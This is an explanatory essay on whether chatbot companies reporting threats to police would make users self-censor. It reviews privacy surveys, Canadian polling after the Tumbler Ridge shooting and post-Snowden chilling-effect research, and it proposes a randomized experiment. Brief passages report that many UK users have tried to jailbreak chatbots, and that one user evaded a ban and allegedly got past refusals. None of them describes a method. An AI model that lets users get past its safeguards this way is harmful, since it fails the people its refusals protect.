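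Another survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found less difference between the uses. Of the 300 American ChatGPT users questioned, 82% considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents objected to companies sharing it regardless of content, recipient or purpose, particularly without consent and anonymisation.

These surveys measure what people dislike, which may not predict what they leave out. A user who strongly dislikes advertising may still type the same things, and someone who worries only slightly about the police might omit the most important sentence.

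### Why worried users keep typing

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who used general chatbots for their mental health. Most named employers, insurers or hackers as a threat. Ten took precautions, such as withholding or disguising details. One of them kept her prompts "super anonymous" so that the chatbot couldn't build a "dossier" on her. The other eleven took no precautions, citing trust, altruism or futility.

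Some people don't protect themselves because they don't know how. In Malki and colleagues' survey, only 29% knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so. Others found precautions made the chatbot less useful, because vague questions got generic answers. A few had given up, including one who said "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

Chatbots also encourage people to confide in them. Christakis points out that they feel private but offer nothing like professional secrecy. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person. Those who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. When Ive and colleagues asked people about subjects such as their pets and their morning routine, they got more detailed answers with a chatbot than with an online form. But the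 researchers had promised everyone that the data would be anonymous and stay on local computers, so the result is weak evidence of what people would tell a chatbot after a warning.

The survey itself may also create some of the concern. Most of Malki and colleagues' participants had never heard that staff might read their chats, and people who start worrying about this because of a questionnaire may have stopped by their next chat.

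Fear of being flagged evidently doesn't stop everyone from experimenting. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a representative survey of 3,270 UK adults in 2024, found that a quarter of those who used chatbots at least weekly had tried to jailbreak one, often out of curiosity or for fun.

Surveys can also miss self-censorship. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* discusses a telephone survey in which 77.2% of Muslim Americans said they knew no other Muslims who had changed their online habits to avoid surveillance. It suggests that some may have known such people but not wanted to tell an interviewer. Chat logs miss self-censorship too, because even logs full of personal disclosures don't contain what people decided not to type.

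### Do people want companies to report threats?

The Logic, a Canadian business news site, ran the most direct poll, surveying its subscribers two months after Tumbler Ridge. In it, 77% supported a legal requirement for chatbot companies to report suspected violence, 10% opposed it and 13% were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). Fewer than 1% said they "greatly" trusted technology and social media companies to protect their data. Many subscribers therefore want companies they don't greatly trust with their data to report dangerous users, which is consistent if they think the danger matters more.

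Subscribers to a business news site don't represent Canadians as a whole, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. The published question also refers to "suspected violence", while the article describes the proposal as covering suspected imminent violence, a much narrower duty. Some supporters might change their minds if the question included the number of harmless people the police would visit for each real attacker.

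Representative polls have covered broader worries. The Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 79% of 1,454 Canadians were concerned about chatbots violating privacy, but the survey took place before the shooting. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That worry could make people favour reporting, but we can't infer from it what threshold they would accept.

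### Self-censorship after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, including PRISM, a programme that collected data from internet companies. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after they learned about the surveillance.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends to track 282 search terms in eleven countries and found that searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and criticised reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", although users abroad did. This suggests that Americans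 were reacting to the government rather than to the general risk of embarrassment.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes several weaknesses in the study: the data ended in December 2013, Google published only adjusted figures, there was no true control group, and some people may have switched to another search engine.

Penney studied Wikipedia instead, using monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted this model:

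Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the total number of views in month t, Dₜ changes from 0 to 1 after the leaks, Pₜ counts the months since then, and εₜ is the error. The coefficient β₂ measures the immediate drop in views, and β₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

Views fell immediately by about 30%, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. With that article excluded, a monthly gain of about 41,000 views also became a monthly loss of about 26,000. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so the leaks might explain roughly ten percentage points of the drop.

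Comparisons with other articles mostly support Penney. Articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, lost only about 2% of their views. The comparison with articles about domestic security agencies is less convincing, because their estimated drop was 7% or 19% depending on the statistical method, though neither figure was statistically significant.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile phones. That gradual shift could explain some of the long-term decline, but it doesn't explain the sudden drop well.

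A more serious problem is that views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks, according to *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019). The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. Salzberg also found no lasting decline in data up to 2018. He examined the data for the US government, which Wikipedia's parent foundation was suing over surveillance, but anyone can check when the views peaked.

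The leaks probably made some people more cautious, but the effect seems to have been small and may have been brief. Penney cites a study by Sören Preibusch in which changes in Bing searches and the use of privacy tools "faded quickly".

Chatbot users might react more strongly, because typing a violent thought reveals more than opening an encyclopedia article and companies really do report some users, or less strongly, because a chatbot feels like a confidant. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If fear of being reported silenced 5% of them, 60,000 fewer people would raise the subject each week. The 5% comes from Google searches, so this calculation shows only how much a small effect could matter.

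### A lost warning or a deterred attacker?

NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* argues that chatbots may encounter private signs of planned violence before the police know of any risk. It proposes human-reviewed referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats, and a possible route to the 988 crisis line for people in distress. Neither can help someone who has stopped confiding in a chatbot. Millions of people turn to chatbots in a mental health crisis, according to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*. If they don't know that companies treat suicide and threats differently, news of an arrest for threats could frighten them into silence too.

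Silence could also mean deterrence is working. A man who expects to be reported to the police may not ask for help with an attack, and he may abandon the plan if he can't get help elsewhere. A chatbot that discusses his grievances at length might also make them worse, so ending those conversations could be good in itself.

But someone deterred from asking a chatbot about an attack may still carry it out. If the chatbot would have refused anyway, the attacker loses little by not asking, while the company loses its warning. Deterrence therefore does the most good where refusals fail, as they allegedly did in the Tumbler Ridge case. That user apparently wasn't deterred, since she opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. One case can't show how others behave, but people in distress and cautious novelists seem at least as likely to stop asking as someone determined to kill.

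### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what chatbot users disclose after being warned that staff might review or report their messages.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) comes fairly close. Participants talked to a chatbot presented either as a companion that remembered them or as a stranger in each conversation. When the first conversation was about emotions, those talking to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing their feelings. This suggests memory can inhibit people, but the experiment didn't involve reporting. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a simulated ChatGPT with and without a panel that pointed out sensitive content. They learned about privacy from the panel, which contained no threat of a report.

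A better experiment would ask people to talk to a chatbot about a time when they were very angry or desperate, after randomly showing them one of five notices:

- nobody outside the research team will see the chat
- a company may train a model on it
- a company may use it to choose advertisements
- staff may read it if software flags it
- staff may read it if software flags it, and may call the police if they see a danger

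The notices would have to be true, so the researchers would need to handle each group's conversations as its notice described. They would also need to provide support for anyone in crisis. People who didn't know which notice each participant had seen would count the disclosures. Comparing the last two groups would separate fear of the police from dislike of being read, and the training and advertising groups would show whether people are more candid when their conversations are kept out of those uses.

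The researchers would also need to estimate what people left out. They could give half of each group four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I held back a thought about hurting someone". Participants would say only how many were true, not which ones. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.1, the researchers could estimate that about 10% had held back such a thought, without asking anyone to admit it individually.

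Suppose 20% of people disclose a violent or suicidal thought when they expect privacy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group, or 4,500 in total. They could test deterrence with something minor, such as cheating in a paid quiz. They would measure whether the notices stop people from asking the chatbot for help cheating, and whether those people then cheat with a search engine instead.

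A sample of 4,500 is too small to test whether a warning prevents killings. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the sample would almost certainly include none of them. OpenAI could show the warnings to millions of its users and count disclosures by subject without having staff read the chats, but it still couldn't tell whether a user who stopped mentioning an attack had given up the plan or only stopped writing about it.
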